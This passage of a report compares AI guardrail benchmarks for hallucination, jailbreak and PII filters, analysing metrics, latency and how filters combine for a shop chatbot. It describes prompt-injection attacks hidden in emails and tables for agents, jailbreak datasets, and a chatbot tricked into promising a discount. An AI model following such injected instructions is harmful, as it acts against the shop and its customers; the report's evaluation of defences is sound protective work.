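| HHEM | Vectara | 0.632 |
| Grounded Generation | Google | 0.496 |

The top two are close together and well ahead of the rest. The test data contains 693 labelled errors of seven types. The examples below use the shop's returns policy and the usual meanings of these terms.

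| Type of error | Example | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity (the wrong person or thing) | "You can return unused gift cards." | 128 | 115 |
| Predicate (the wrong action or relation) | "You can get a refund for sale items." | 116 | 76 |
| Circumstance (the wrong time, place or condition) | "You have 30 days from delivery." | 82 | 78 |
| Coreference (a word such as "it" that refers to the wrong thing) | "It costs $5", where "it" seems to mean the jacket | 98 in total | |

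The public copy of this dataset has 889 rows, according to its Guardrails AI listing. If each of the 693 errors has its own row, 78% of the rows contain an error. A detector that flagged every row would then have an F1 of 0.88, higher than any of the five products. The company may have counted supported answers as the positives, averaged F1 over both kinds of answer, or put several errors in one row, any of which would change what a score of 0.77 means.

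In the jailbreak data, the attack types that Guardrails AI lists add up to 2,950 examples, while the public dataset has about 18,300 rows. If the remaining rows are harmless, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of only 0.28. The best jailbreak score, 0.81, is just 0.04 higher than the other category's best score of 0.77, but it is a much better result because flagging everything in that category scores 0.88.

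The top two jailbreak scores are also very close, with Detect Jailbreak at 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku, a general language model from 2024, at 0.8101. Guardrails AI reports that Haiku caught more attacks but also raised many more false alarms. It calls Detect Jailbreak's score a "Max F1 score", which normally means the F1 at whichever threshold works best. A customer who uses a different threshold may get a much worse result.

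Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, an undated comparison by an outside consultancy, gives some reason to worry about this. It tested each product with its default settings on a set of prompts, about a third of them malicious. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt, which implies an F1 of about 0.5. LLM Guard flagged none. The guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all scored above 0.8. Wavestone may have used a different Guardrails AI filter from the one in the Index, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that the shop should check a product's default settings before relying on its best published score.

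F1 also doesn't show how a filter trades missed cases against false alarms. Guardrails AI reports that its competitor check caught 82% of competitor mentions, while the tools from Google and Microsoft missed more than half. But the check's F1 of 0.665 implies a precision of about 56%, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. The Google and Microsoft tools wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 2,000 good items, so a company that blocks text automatically might prefer them.

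Judging by that last figure, the company probably counted words or phrases in this category rather than whole texts, unless both rivals made no false alarms. The public competitor dataset has only 588 rows, so a single false alarm on a whole text would give a rate of at least 1 in 588. If the company did count words or phrases, the 0.67 for competitor mentions and the 0.77 for hallucination may not measure the same kind of item.

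PII detection had the lowest top F1 score of the six categories. Microsoft's Presidio had good precision but found only 39% of the personal details, while another tool, Gliner, found more of them but raised more false alarms. The top F1 score for hallucination detection was higher than those for three other categories, but F1 scores can't rank categories by difficulty.

### The same judges on hallucinations and jailbreaks

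OpenAI's guardrails library uses an LLM judge for both its hallucination check and its jailbreak filter. The company tested the same four models in both roles, which makes its results more useful than a comparison of unrelated products. All four models date from 2025. The test sets of OpenAI (hallucination) and OpenAI (jailbreaks) have little in common apart from an even split between good and bad items:

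| | Hallucination test | Jailbreak test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 300 statements | 4,000 conversations |
| Bad items | Statements that the reference documents contradict or don't support | Jailbreak attempts from three public collections |
| Good items | Supported statements, and statements with no checkable claim | Harmless prompts that gpt-4.1 expanded into five-turn conversations |
| What the judge needs | Relevant passages from 15 financial filings by Microsoft, Oracle and Ford | The conversation |

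The models' ranking changes almost completely between the two tests:

| Model | AUROC, hallucination | AUROC, jailbreaks | Precision at 0.80 recall, hallucination | Precision at 0.80 recall, jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5 | 0.854 | 0.994 | 0.732 | 0.993 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.832 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.785 | 0.999 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.876 | 0.928 | 0.806 | 0.968 |

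gpt-5-mini had the highest AUROC for detecting hallucinations and the lowest for detecting jailbreaks. gpt-4.1 had the highest for jailbreaks and the third highest for hallucinations. The shop can set a different model for each check, and these results are a good reason to consider it.

The hallucination test is too small to distinguish between the other three models. With 150 statements of each kind, chance could move an AUROC of 0.87 by about 0.04 in either direction. But gpt-5-mini's lead is larger than that, so it is probably real.

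Its poor AUROC on jailbreaks, 0.813, is stranger. Its precision was 0.832 at recalls of both 0.80 and 0.95, so one threshold must catch at least 95% of the jailbreaks while flagging about 20% of the harmless conversations. If the flagged harmless conversations had the same scores as the jailbreaks, the AUROC would be about 0.88 or higher. The actual AUROC is lower, so most of the flagged harmless conversations must have scored above most of the jailbreaks.

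The library needs the judge's confidence that a conversation is a jailbreak, but the judge may sometimes have given its confidence that the conversation was harmless. This would partly explain the low AUROC, and a clearer prompt might fix it. Precision at a recall of 0.80 is less affected, and on that measure all four models did better on jailbreaks than on hallucinations.

That still doesn't establish that hallucinations are harder to detect. About three-quarters of the attempts in the jailbreak collections come from the Red Queen corpus, which OpenAI describes as collected with gpt-4o attacks. Attacks produced in bulk may follow patterns that a good judge easily recognises. One of the four judges, gpt-4.1, also wrote the harmless conversations. Near-perfect scores here don't mean that gpt-4.1 would catch 99.9% of what determined people would try on the shop's chatbot.

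### Accuracy with larger document stores

The hallucination judge can also fail when the search retrieves the wrong passages. OpenAI measured this by running its check with four document stores. The smallest held one filing from each company, and the next held five from each. The two largest added other financial documents from a public dataset.

| Model | AUROC, 1 MB | AUROC, 3 MB | AUROC, 11 MB | AUROC, 105 MB |
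| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 |

The default model lost the most accuracy. Its precision at a recall of 0.95 fell from 0.851 with the smallest store to 0.722 with the largest, which implies that its false positive rate rose from about 17% to about 37%.

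OpenAI's written conclusions don't fit these numbers very well. OpenAI calls the default model relatively stable and says the effect of store size is less severe beyond 11 MB. But the default model's AUROC fell by 0.060 between 11 MB and 105 MB, compared with 0.014 between 3 MB and 11 MB. OpenAI also reports a significant drop for gpt-5 at larger sizes, although gpt-5 scored best with the largest store. The differences between its scores are small enough to be mostly due to chance.

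The change from 1 MB to 3 MB is harder to interpret than the later ones. If only one of the 15 filings supports a statement and the small store lacks that filing, the statement becomes unsupported and its label would need to change. The increases to 11 MB and 105 MB mostly add irrelevant material, so they are a cleaner test of the search.

A shop with three pages of policies should therefore expect different results from a bank with thousands of documents, even if both use the same judge and threshold. The size of the document collection doesn't affect the jailbreak filter, which doesn't search for anything. Some of the gap between hallucination detection and jailbreak detection in OpenAI's tests may come from the search, and a better judge would not remove that part.

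### One model for several risks

IBM's Granite Guardian allows a closer comparison because one fine-tuned model covers several categories. Padhi and colleagues built the 2024 version in two sizes, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains the text to check, a definition of one risk, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". Changing the definition switches the model from filtering violent content to checking groundedness.

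The model's score comes from the probabilities of its first word, so it avoids the ties that occur when a judge writes down a confidence number. The software takes the 20 likeliest first tokens, adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes" in any capitalisation, and does the same for "no". The score is then:

P(risk) = yes total / (yes total + no total)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" has 0.10 and "No" has 0.30, the totals are 0.60 for yes and 0.30 for no, and the score is 0.67. A developer can set a threshold anywhere on this scale.

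Much of the training data for harmful content came from human labels. In the first round, three people independently labelled each of 7,000 pairs of a prompt and a response. They marked both parts as safe or unsafe and chose a category. A later round concentrated on examples where an early version of the model was unsure. The reported agreement between labellers was lowest for jailbreaking:

| Category | Agreement on prompts | Agreement on responses |
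| --- | --- | --- |
| Unethical behaviour | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Sexual content | 0.890 | 0.822 |
| Bias | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Violence | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Profanity | 0.817 | 0.842 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.725 | 0.670 |

In one of the paper's examples of a jailbreak, the user asks "out of curiosity" what general rules people follow when they choose passwords. People might disagree about whether this is a jailbreak, because the user could want help guessing passwords or could just be curious.

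The annotators did not label groundedness, so the paper has no agreement figure for it. IBM's team instead combined existing datasets with wrong answers written by a language model. In one example, the document describes the American folk singer Peggy Seeger, who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years, and the question asks for the nationality of her husband's wife. The planted wrong answer is "British". This error is subtler than a random change of country, but it was still written on request rather than made naturally.

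Padhi and colleagues report that the larger model has an AUROC of 0.871 on harmful content and 0.854 on groundedness. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a single AUROC calculated on all the harmful-content data pooled together, while the second is an average of nine separate AUROCs. Averaging the eight separate AUROCs that the paper gives for harmful content produces 0.90, which widens the gap from about 0.02 to about 0.05.

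This is evidence that groundedness was harder for Granite Guardian than harmful content in general, but the tests used too broad a definition of harm to be evidence about jailbreaks. The paper separately reports 100% recall on the jailbreak prompts in one dataset, ToxicChat, but gives no false positive rate for that result.

A model that covers many risks can be nearly as good at checking groundedness as a specialist. On the same nine datasets, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had an average AUROC of 0.873, 0.019 higher than Granite Guardian's. Both did much better on some datasets than others. Granite Guardian's AUROC ranged from 0.719 on one set of news summaries to 0.946 on a set of claims from conversations, so its score depended more on which groundedness dataset was used than on whether it was tested for groundedness or harm.

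### Granite Guardian 4.1 and its two measures

IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026. Ollama, a company that distributes open models, describes it on its *Granite Guardian 4.1* page as an 8-billion-parameter model for English text that can give a verdict immediately or reason first. It covers harm, jailbreaks, groundedness, relevance and tool calls, and users can write their own criteria.

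IBM illustrates the tool-call check with a request for 15 comments on a video. The available function expects an argument named `aweme_id`, but the model's call uses `video_id`. The request makes sense and the number of comments is right, but the call would probably fail, so Granite Guardian flags it. IBM classifies this as a hallucination, along with calls that use invented values or functions that don't exist.

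The comparison with version 3.3 below, without reasoning, comes from IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*:

| Risk | Measure | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Groundedness | Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| Tool-call errors | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The scores in the last column don't establish that groundedness is slightly harder than the other two categories. The two balanced accuracies use the same formula, but on different data. Neither can be meaningfully compared with the F1 for harmful content, because F1 depends on the share of test items that are harmful.

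Suppose a detector catches 79% of bad items and wrongly flags 21% of good ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.79 on any mix of items, but its F1 is not:

| Share of items that are bad | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Some of the harmful-content sets make this worse because they contain no harmless examples. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so a filter can't raise a false alarm on them, and its precision is 100% if it flags anything. Granite Guardian 4.1's F1 of 0.78 on HarmBench therefore means that it caught only about 64% of the prompts. A filter that flagged every text would score 1.00. Balanced accuracy can't be calculated on such a set because it requires results on harmless examples too.

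Groundedness scores also vary widely between datasets. Version 4.1 without reasoning scored 0.598 on summaries of CNN articles, 0.603 on answers to experts' questions, 0.834 on RAGTruth and 0.889 on Reveal. Letting the model reason first raised the average groundedness score only from 0.760 to 0.764 and lowered the harmful-content and tool-call scores by 0.01 each, so reasoning seems to add little in any of the three categories.

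IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports how earlier Granite Guardian models did on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The best Granite models scored 86%, compared with 82% for the best rival. This outside comparison is better evidence than IBM's own tests, but the article describes GuardBench as a test of harmful or malicious prompts and answers. The shop couldn't tell from a high rank there whether the model can catch a wrong return deadline.

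### A different measure for each NeMo rail

NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports tests from 2023 and 2024, mostly with models long out of date. The tests are still a useful example because readers can convert the raw figures for some rails to the same measure.

| Rail | Test items | What NVIDIA reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking | 100 correct answers and 100 artificial wrong ones | Accuracy on each kind of answer |
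| Input moderation | 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones | Share of harmful prompts blocked, and share of helpful ones allowed |
| Hallucination | Mostly questions with a false premise | Share of questions intercepted |
| Dialogue | Banking questions and small talk | Accuracy at identifying what the user wants and choosing the next step |

For fact-checking and input moderation, averaging the two shares gives balanced accuracy. The conversion below covers the three OpenAI models that NVIDIA used for both rails:

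| Model | Fact-checking | Input moderation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 80.5% | 87.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 81.5% | 88.5% |

All three models did better on harmful prompts, but with 100 items of each kind, chance could explain most of the gap for any one model. The harmful prompts also mixed jailbreak attempts with abusive messages, which can be very easy to recognise.

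The input moderation score of a fourth model, Google's gemini-1.0-pro, depends on how errors are counted. The model blocked 63 of the 100 harmful prompts, but another 36 triggered an error. Its balanced accuracy is 80% if errors count as misses and 98% if they count as blocks. It scored 92.5% on fact-checking, so the counting rule determines which task it did better on. NVIDIA reported the errors separately because the rail's own prompt could have caused them.

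The hallucination rail checks whether repeated answers agree. NVIDIA tested it on unanswerable questions such as "What is the capital of the moon?" Without the rail, text-davinci-003 recognised none of the questions as unanswerable and gpt-3.5-turbo recognised 65%. The rail caught 70% of the questions that text-davinci-003 missed and 71% of those that gpt-3.5-turbo missed, raising the totals to 70% and 90%. These results can't be converted to balanced accuracy because the test included no ordinary questions, which are needed to calculate how often the rail would block a correct answer.

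In January 2024, NVIDIA also tested another version of the input check, with a longer prompt, on two sets of user messages. It produced one of the clearest examples of F1 misleading a reader:

| Test set | Share harmful | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | About 31% | 88% | About 45% | 0.62 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 85% | About 35% | 0.27 |

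On ToxicChat, the check had nearly the same recall and wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless messages, so its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at about 75% compared with 72%. But its F1 was less than half as high, because ToxicChat contains far fewer harmful messages.

### When two scores are comparable

Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail has a rule to prevent misleading comparisons. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the library treats two scores as comparable only if they match in five ways:

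- the version of the dataset
- the rule for which labels count as positive
- the measure
- the method of choosing a threshold
- the software that ran the test

The library shows a missing score as a dash so that readers don't mistake it for a zero. It also records the source of each number and can mark a detector that was trained on the dataset used to test it.

Under this rule, hallucination and jailbreak scores can't appear in the same ranking because they come from different datasets. That limit is sensible for a table that helps people choose a product, but a researcher comparing the difficulty of two categories has to relax the first condition and make the two datasets as similar as possible.

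*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, describes tests run with any-guardrail. One test checked whether filters catch instructions that an attacker might hide in emails and tables for an AI agent to follow. The dataset contained 11,250 emails with attacks, 22,550 tables with attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts. The email and table parts of the test used the same harmless prompts, so we can calculate how often each filter flagged them.

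| Filter | Recall, emails | F1, emails | Recall, tables | F1, tables | Harmless prompts flagged (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 96% | 0.86 | 94% | 0.91 | About 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 0.87 | 2% | 0.03 | About 6% |
| Deepset | 100% | 0.78 | 100% | 0.87 | About 56% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 0.63 | 9% | 0.17 | About 1% |

Deepset caught all the attacks in both halves and flagged the same harmless prompts, but its F1 rose from 0.78 on emails to 0.87 on tables, only because the dataset has twice as many tables as emails. Sentinel's sharp drop on tables is a real failure that a test on emails alone would have missed.

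The post recommends PIGuard, the only filter with good F1 scores in both halves. But PIGuard blocked about a quarter of harmless prompts, which would be far too many for most applications. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests, not emails or tables, so a filter could partly succeed by recognising the format, and PIGuard might well flag more than a quarter of real emails.

The second test used two customisable judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, to find errors in 13,054 tool calls. FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09 and GLIDER had 0.38. With three worked examples in its prompt, FlowJudge reached 0.50 in each of three runs, but many of its individual verdicts changed from run to run. Agreement between runs was only 0.26 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

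In one case, an agent correctly called a function to look up a driver's speeding record. FlowJudge scored the call three times on a scale from 0 to 2, giving it 1, 2 and 1. In its first explanation, it listed all the required details as present but then lowered the score for missing details. A shop that relied on such a judge could block a refund request and then allow an identical one.

Neither judge was built for tool calls. Granite Guardian's training included them, and its balanced accuracy of 0.79 suggests that a small model can do the task. The datasets and measures differ, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A category can look very hard mainly because nobody has yet trained detectors for it.

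### Is hallucination the hardest category?

Several of these results do point that way, especially where the same model did both tasks:

| Test | Hallucination | Other category | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's four judges, precision at 0.80 recall | 0.73 to 0.81 | Jailbreaks: 0.83 to 0.999 | Hallucination |
| OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, AUROC | 0.934 | Jailbreaks: 0.813 | Jailbreaks |
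| NVIDIA's three OpenAI models, balanced accuracy | 80.5% to 82.5% | Harmful prompts: 85.0% to 88.5% | Hallucination |
| Padhi and colleagues' larger model, average AUROC | 0.854 | Harmful content: 0.90 | Hallucination |
| Guardrails AI's best products, F1 | 0.77 | Jailbreaks: 0.81; PII: 0.65 | PII |

The OpenAI comparison is the strongest evidence in favour, because the gaps are large for three of the four judges and both test sets were half good and half bad. But the hallucination judge depended on a search, while the jailbreak judge needed only its input. NVIDIA's and IBM's comparisons involve harmful content in general, which is often easier to recognise than a disguised jailbreak. The Guardrails AI scores are the weakest evidence on either side because of differences in prevalence and probably in what counts as one item.

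The hardest tests in each category also don't show whether hallucination detectors are less reliable than jailbreak and PII filters. Many hallucination detectors did little better than guessing on PlaceboBench and FaithBench, but jailbreak filters have also failed badly against some attacks, and PII filters on some documents. Testers can make filters in any of the three categories look nearly useless by choosing difficult enough examples.

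A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. When a general language model is the judge, checking an answer against a long or poorly chosen reference text seems harder than recognising a familiar jailbreak. The evidence doesn't cover new jailbreaks written by people who have studied the filter. It is also too limited to show whether hallucinations are harder to detect than PII, since none of these benchmarks used the same detector for both and scored it the same way.

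A fair comparison would need to keep more things the same. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 good items and 200 bad ones for each category, all from its own chatbot. It uses the same language model as the judge for every category and scores whole messages, so a PII filter gets credit for flagging a message that contains a phone number, whether or not it marks the exact characters. It sets each threshold on separate data so that the filter flags 1% of good items, then compares recall. With 200 bad items, chance could move each recall figure by up to about 7 percentage points either way, so chance could easily explain a gap of 5 points.

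The labels would need the same care in every category. The shop could have three people label each item independently and report how often they agreed. If they agreed on 95% of the personal data but only 75% of the hallucinations, a lower score for the hallucination check might partly reflect uncertain labels. Removing every disputed item would make the labels more reliable, but it could also remove the hardest cases from one category and very few cases from another.

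The shop should also run the hallucination test twice, once with the correct policy passage supplied by hand and once with whatever the application's search finds. The difference in recall would show how much of the difficulty comes from the search. The jailbreak test also needs two versions, one with old attempts and one with new attempts by people who can see which of their messages the filter blocks.

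Collecting the bad items in the same way would be the hardest part. The chatbot will produce 200 hallucinations if the shop waits long enough, but it may never receive 200 real jailbreak attempts. The shop would probably have to pay people to write them, and the filter's recall would depend on how skilled those writers were.

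## Running the filters together

If the shop puts all three filters on its chatbot, their delays and false alarms add up on each reply. The order of the filters affects how long the customer waits and whether a wrong answer reaches them before a filter catches it.

### Which filters can start early

The jailbreak and PII filters can start as soon as the customer's message arrives, but the hallucination check has to wait for the model's answer. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs its jailbreak and PII filters before calling the model and its hallucination check on the response.

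The jailbreak filter can finish before the model starts or run in parallel with it. Running them in parallel is faster, but the shop pays for answers that the filter then blocks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first when starting the model is too costly or risky. For example, if the shop's agent can issue refunds, a jailbreak verdict that arrives two seconds later may come after the refund has been issued.

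Filters that change the text are harder to run in parallel. If the PII filter masks a phone number while another filter is reading the same message, the result can depend on which filter finishes first. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running such filters in sequence.

The order of the filters also matters after the model has replied. Suppose the draft contains "We'll collect the jacket from 12 Elm Street", and the PII filter masks the address first. The hallucination check would then compare "[ADDRESS]" with the order record and couldn't verify the address. It's better to check the draft before masking it, as long as the detector is allowed to handle personal data.

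When an application passes work between several agents, OpenAI's agent toolkit runs input guardrails only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. If an agent in the middle issues a refund, neither type of guardrail checks the refund, so the developer has to attach a check to the refund tool.

### When the answer streams

A chatbot can hold its answer back until a check finishes, or show the text while the check runs. OpenAI's library holds the text back by default. Its streaming mode shows the text immediately, so bad content may appear briefly before a guardrail stops it, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

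AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice. The default mode scans each chunk of text before sending it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if it finds a problem, but it can't mask personal data, presumably because the customer may already have the text. Portkey, which sells software for managing calls to language models, only reports the results of output checks on streamed answers, so developers have to write their own code to hide the answer or try again.

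Holding back the whole answer loses the main benefit of streaming. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* describes a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, in which the first words appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The streaming version sent text first and then checked it in chunks of 200 tokens. The shop's whole draft would fit in one chunk, so the customer could read the 30-day deadline before the check began.

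*Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this exposure by dividing the time a check takes by the time the model needs for one token. If the ratio is below 1, the check finishes before the next token appears. Suppose the shop's model writes 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds (ms). An 80 ms detector has a ratio of 4, so about three extra tokens are released before it finishes. A 7-second judge has a ratio of 350. Most customer-service replies are shorter than 350 tokens, so they would end before the judge finishes.

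Checking one sentence at a time is a compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the extra delay based on the time per check (D), the number of sentences (M) and the time the model takes to write one sentence (t). Its average answer has 16 sentence chunks of about 10 tokens each, and its detector for unsafe content takes 36 ms. At 50 tokens a second, t is 0.2 seconds.

| When the check runs | Extra delay | With a 36 ms check | With a 7.1 s check |
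| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once, after the whole answer | D | 0.04 s | 7.1 s |
| After each sentence, with the model paused | M × D | 0.58 s | 114 s |
| On each sentence while the model writes the next | D + (M − 1) × max(0, D − t) | 0.04 s | 111 s |

A fast detector can check every sentence with almost no added delay, because it finishes before the model has written the next one. Checking every sentence is impractical with a slow judge, although the last column overstates the delay if a single sentence takes less time to check than a whole answer. A groundedness detector would also need the earlier sentences for context.

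### How long each check takes

OpenAI published delays for the same four judges in both roles. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of checks finish.

| Judge | Hallucination, median | Hallucination, 95th percentile | Jailbreak, median | Jailbreak, 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 7.1 s | 43.2 s | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.1 s | 33.5 s | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
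| gpt-5-mini | 23.0 s | 59.3 s | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |
| gpt-5 | 34.1 s | 525.9 s | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |

The times for the hallucination check include the document search, which probably explains part of the gap. With the default judge, one check in 20 takes more than 43 seconds, and few customers will wait that long. The shop therefore needs a time limit and a rule for whether to send the answer if the check hasn't finished by then.

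The most accurate hallucination judge in OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-mini, typically takes 23 seconds to check an answer. Its median time rose from 19 seconds with the smallest document store to 37 with the largest, while the default judge's stayed at about 7 seconds. OpenAI reports that turning off written reasoning cuts median delays by 40% on average. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster.

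Small hallucination detectors are much faster. LettuceDetect and the probes that Rathmayr and colleagues tested took between 53 and 198 ms per answer. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a post from the open-source project behind the router described above, breaks down the median time for its HaluGate check:

1. A classifier reads the question and decides whether the answer will need checking (12 ms).
2. The software collects the reference text (1 ms).
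3. A detector marks unsupported words in the answer (45 ms).
4. Another classifier labels each marked passage as contradicted or merely unsupported, and drops it if the reference text does support it (18 ms).

The total is 76 ms, but this must be for short reference texts, because the same post gives 125 ms for the detector alone on 4,000 tokens and 365 ms on 16,000.

The post also claims a 72.2% efficiency gain from skipping the roughly 35% of questions that don't need a check, such as requests for poems. Skipping 35% of the checks can't save 72% of the work unless those checks are unusually long. With 4,000 tokens of reference text, the average would fall by 25%, from 125 ms to about 93 ms (12 + 0.65 × 125).

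A large language model can be fast too. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Uber uses to block attacks, off-topic requests and answers that break its policies. Both the input and output filters can block text, so neither can run in the background. Uber wants 90% of calls to finish within 100 ms, which models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't reliably do over the internet. A 30-billion-parameter model on Uber's own servers had a median response time of 25 ms at 50 requests a second, and 90% of calls finished within 61 ms.

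Uber's model is fast partly because it writes only one token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its prompt is also the same every time, so the server can reuse its earlier work on that part. A groundedness judge could write one token too, but its reference text usually changes with the question. The shop could avoid this by putting its whole three-rule policy in the fixed part of the prompt.

Pattern matching is enough to detect card numbers and email addresses, and it takes less than a millisecond in the router that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe. The router's neural classifiers take 10 to 120 ms.

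The AI Guardrails Index lists hallucination-check delays of 4.27 "ms" for ProvenanceLLM, 0.69 for MiniCheck and 0.53 for Microsoft's service, but these figures are probably in seconds. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 131 ms for a small version of MiniCheck on an older chip, and a cloud service could hardly receive a text and return a verdict in half a millisecond. Because the unit is uncertain, the delays Guardrails AI reports shouldn't be compared with the others.

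### One after another or side by side

When filters run in sequence, their times add up, but when they run in parallel, the customer waits only for the slowest. Suppose the shop's model takes 3 seconds to write an answer, the PII filter takes almost no time, and each of the other checks takes its median time.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak filter, then model, then OpenAI's hallucination check | 1.5 + 3 + 7.1 | 11.6 s |
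| Jailbreak filter beside the model, then OpenAI's hallucination check | 3 + 7.1 | 10.1 s |
| Jailbreak filter beside the model, then a small hallucination detector | 3 + 0.1 | 3.1 s |

Running the jailbreak filter at the same time as the model saves 1.5 seconds, while replacing the hallucination judge saves 7 seconds. The shop would have to weigh those 7 seconds against any loss of accuracy on its own answers.

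NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports response times for a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with NVIDIA's own filters and no hallucination check. The average response took 0.91 seconds with no filters, 1.29 with content filters on both input and output, 1.36 with a jailbreak filter added, and 1.44 with a topic filter added as well. Together, the three kinds of filter added about half a second, far less than one hallucination check by OpenAI's default judge takes.

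Running the filters in parallel saves less time when they compete for the same hardware. In the two-chip trial by Rathmayr and colleagues, the faster detector took 80% longer than when it ran alone.

### How false alarms combine

A harmless exchange gets through only if every filter passes it. If the filters' errors are independent and each has a false positive rate f, then:

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃)

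OpenAI's tables imply a false positive rate of about 19% for the default hallucination judge at a recall of 0.80, and about 3% for the default jailbreak judge at a recall of 0.90. Assume that the PII filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and that all three filters block whatever they flag:

1 − 0.81 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.22

The shop would stop about 222 of every 1,000 harmless exchanges. It would still stop 190 if the jailbreak and PII filters never made a mistake, but only about 40 without the hallucination check. The real figure could be quite different, because the 19% comes from statements about company filings, and three short rules are probably easier to check against than filings.

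Correlated errors wouldn't change this total much. If the hallucination check also flagged every harmless exchange that the other two flag, the total would be 19%. If no exchange ever set off two filters, it would be 23%. The range is narrow because one filter causes most of the false alarms. With ten filters that each flag 2% of harmless exchanges, the total could be from 2% to 20%, and it would be 18% if their errors were independent.

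Correlated false alarms affect fewer exchanges overall, but the same customers may be refused repeatedly, for example those who write in a dialect that several filters handle badly.

Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate exchanges in live use, by the company's own figure. Three independent filters running together would each need a false positive rate of about 0.3% to match that.

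### What a second filter can catch

Adding filters for other categories does little to reduce missed hallucinations. If a model answers "How long do I have to return a jacket?" with an unsupported "30 days", a jailbreak filter should pass the question, and a PII filter has nothing to find in the answer. If the hallucination check catches 80% of unsupported answers, all the filters together will catch about 80% too.

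There are some exceptions. If someone tricks the chatbot into promising a 90% discount and the jailbreak filter misses it, the hallucination check may still flag the promise because the policy doesn't support it.

A second hallucination detector helps more. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracks 346 planted hallucinations through a chain of four AI agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer). After the first agent, a GPT-4o judge caught 72.0% and a retrieval-based check caught 91.9%. At least one of them caught 97.7%, which is the rate expected if the two detectors' misses were independent (1 − 0.280 × 0.081).

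After the fourth agent, the two checks caught 50.9% and 67.1% of the hallucinations. Together they caught 76.3%, less than the 84% expected if their misses were independent. The two checks increasingly missed the same hallucinations as the agents rewrote the text. A developer with several agents should therefore check the first agent's output as well as the final answer.

The extra recall usually means more false alarms as well. Suppose two independent detectors each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%:

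| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use one detector | 80% | 10% |
| Flag if either detector objects | 96% | 19% |
| Flag only if both object | 64% | 1% |

Another option is to average the two scores, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with their probe and LettuceDetect.

A second detector helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Agentic Security* (2026) models this with a number, ρ, for how often a second judge repeats the first one's errors. If each detector misses 20% of hallucinations, together they miss 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 1.

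According to the paper, two prompts to models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. The paper recommends a second check that uses a different provider, different evidence, or a fixed rule. For example, the shop could pair an LLM judge with a search for "30 days" in the policy.

Using two different models doesn't help if both rely on the same wrong document, such as the shop's old policy page.

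### Choosing what to do with flagged text

Some responses to a flag do more harm than others when the filter is wrong.

| Action | What a false alarm costs | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask a detail | The chatbot loses something it may need, such as a collection address | Personal data |
| Refuse the request | The customer has to reword it or give up | Likely jailbreak attempts |
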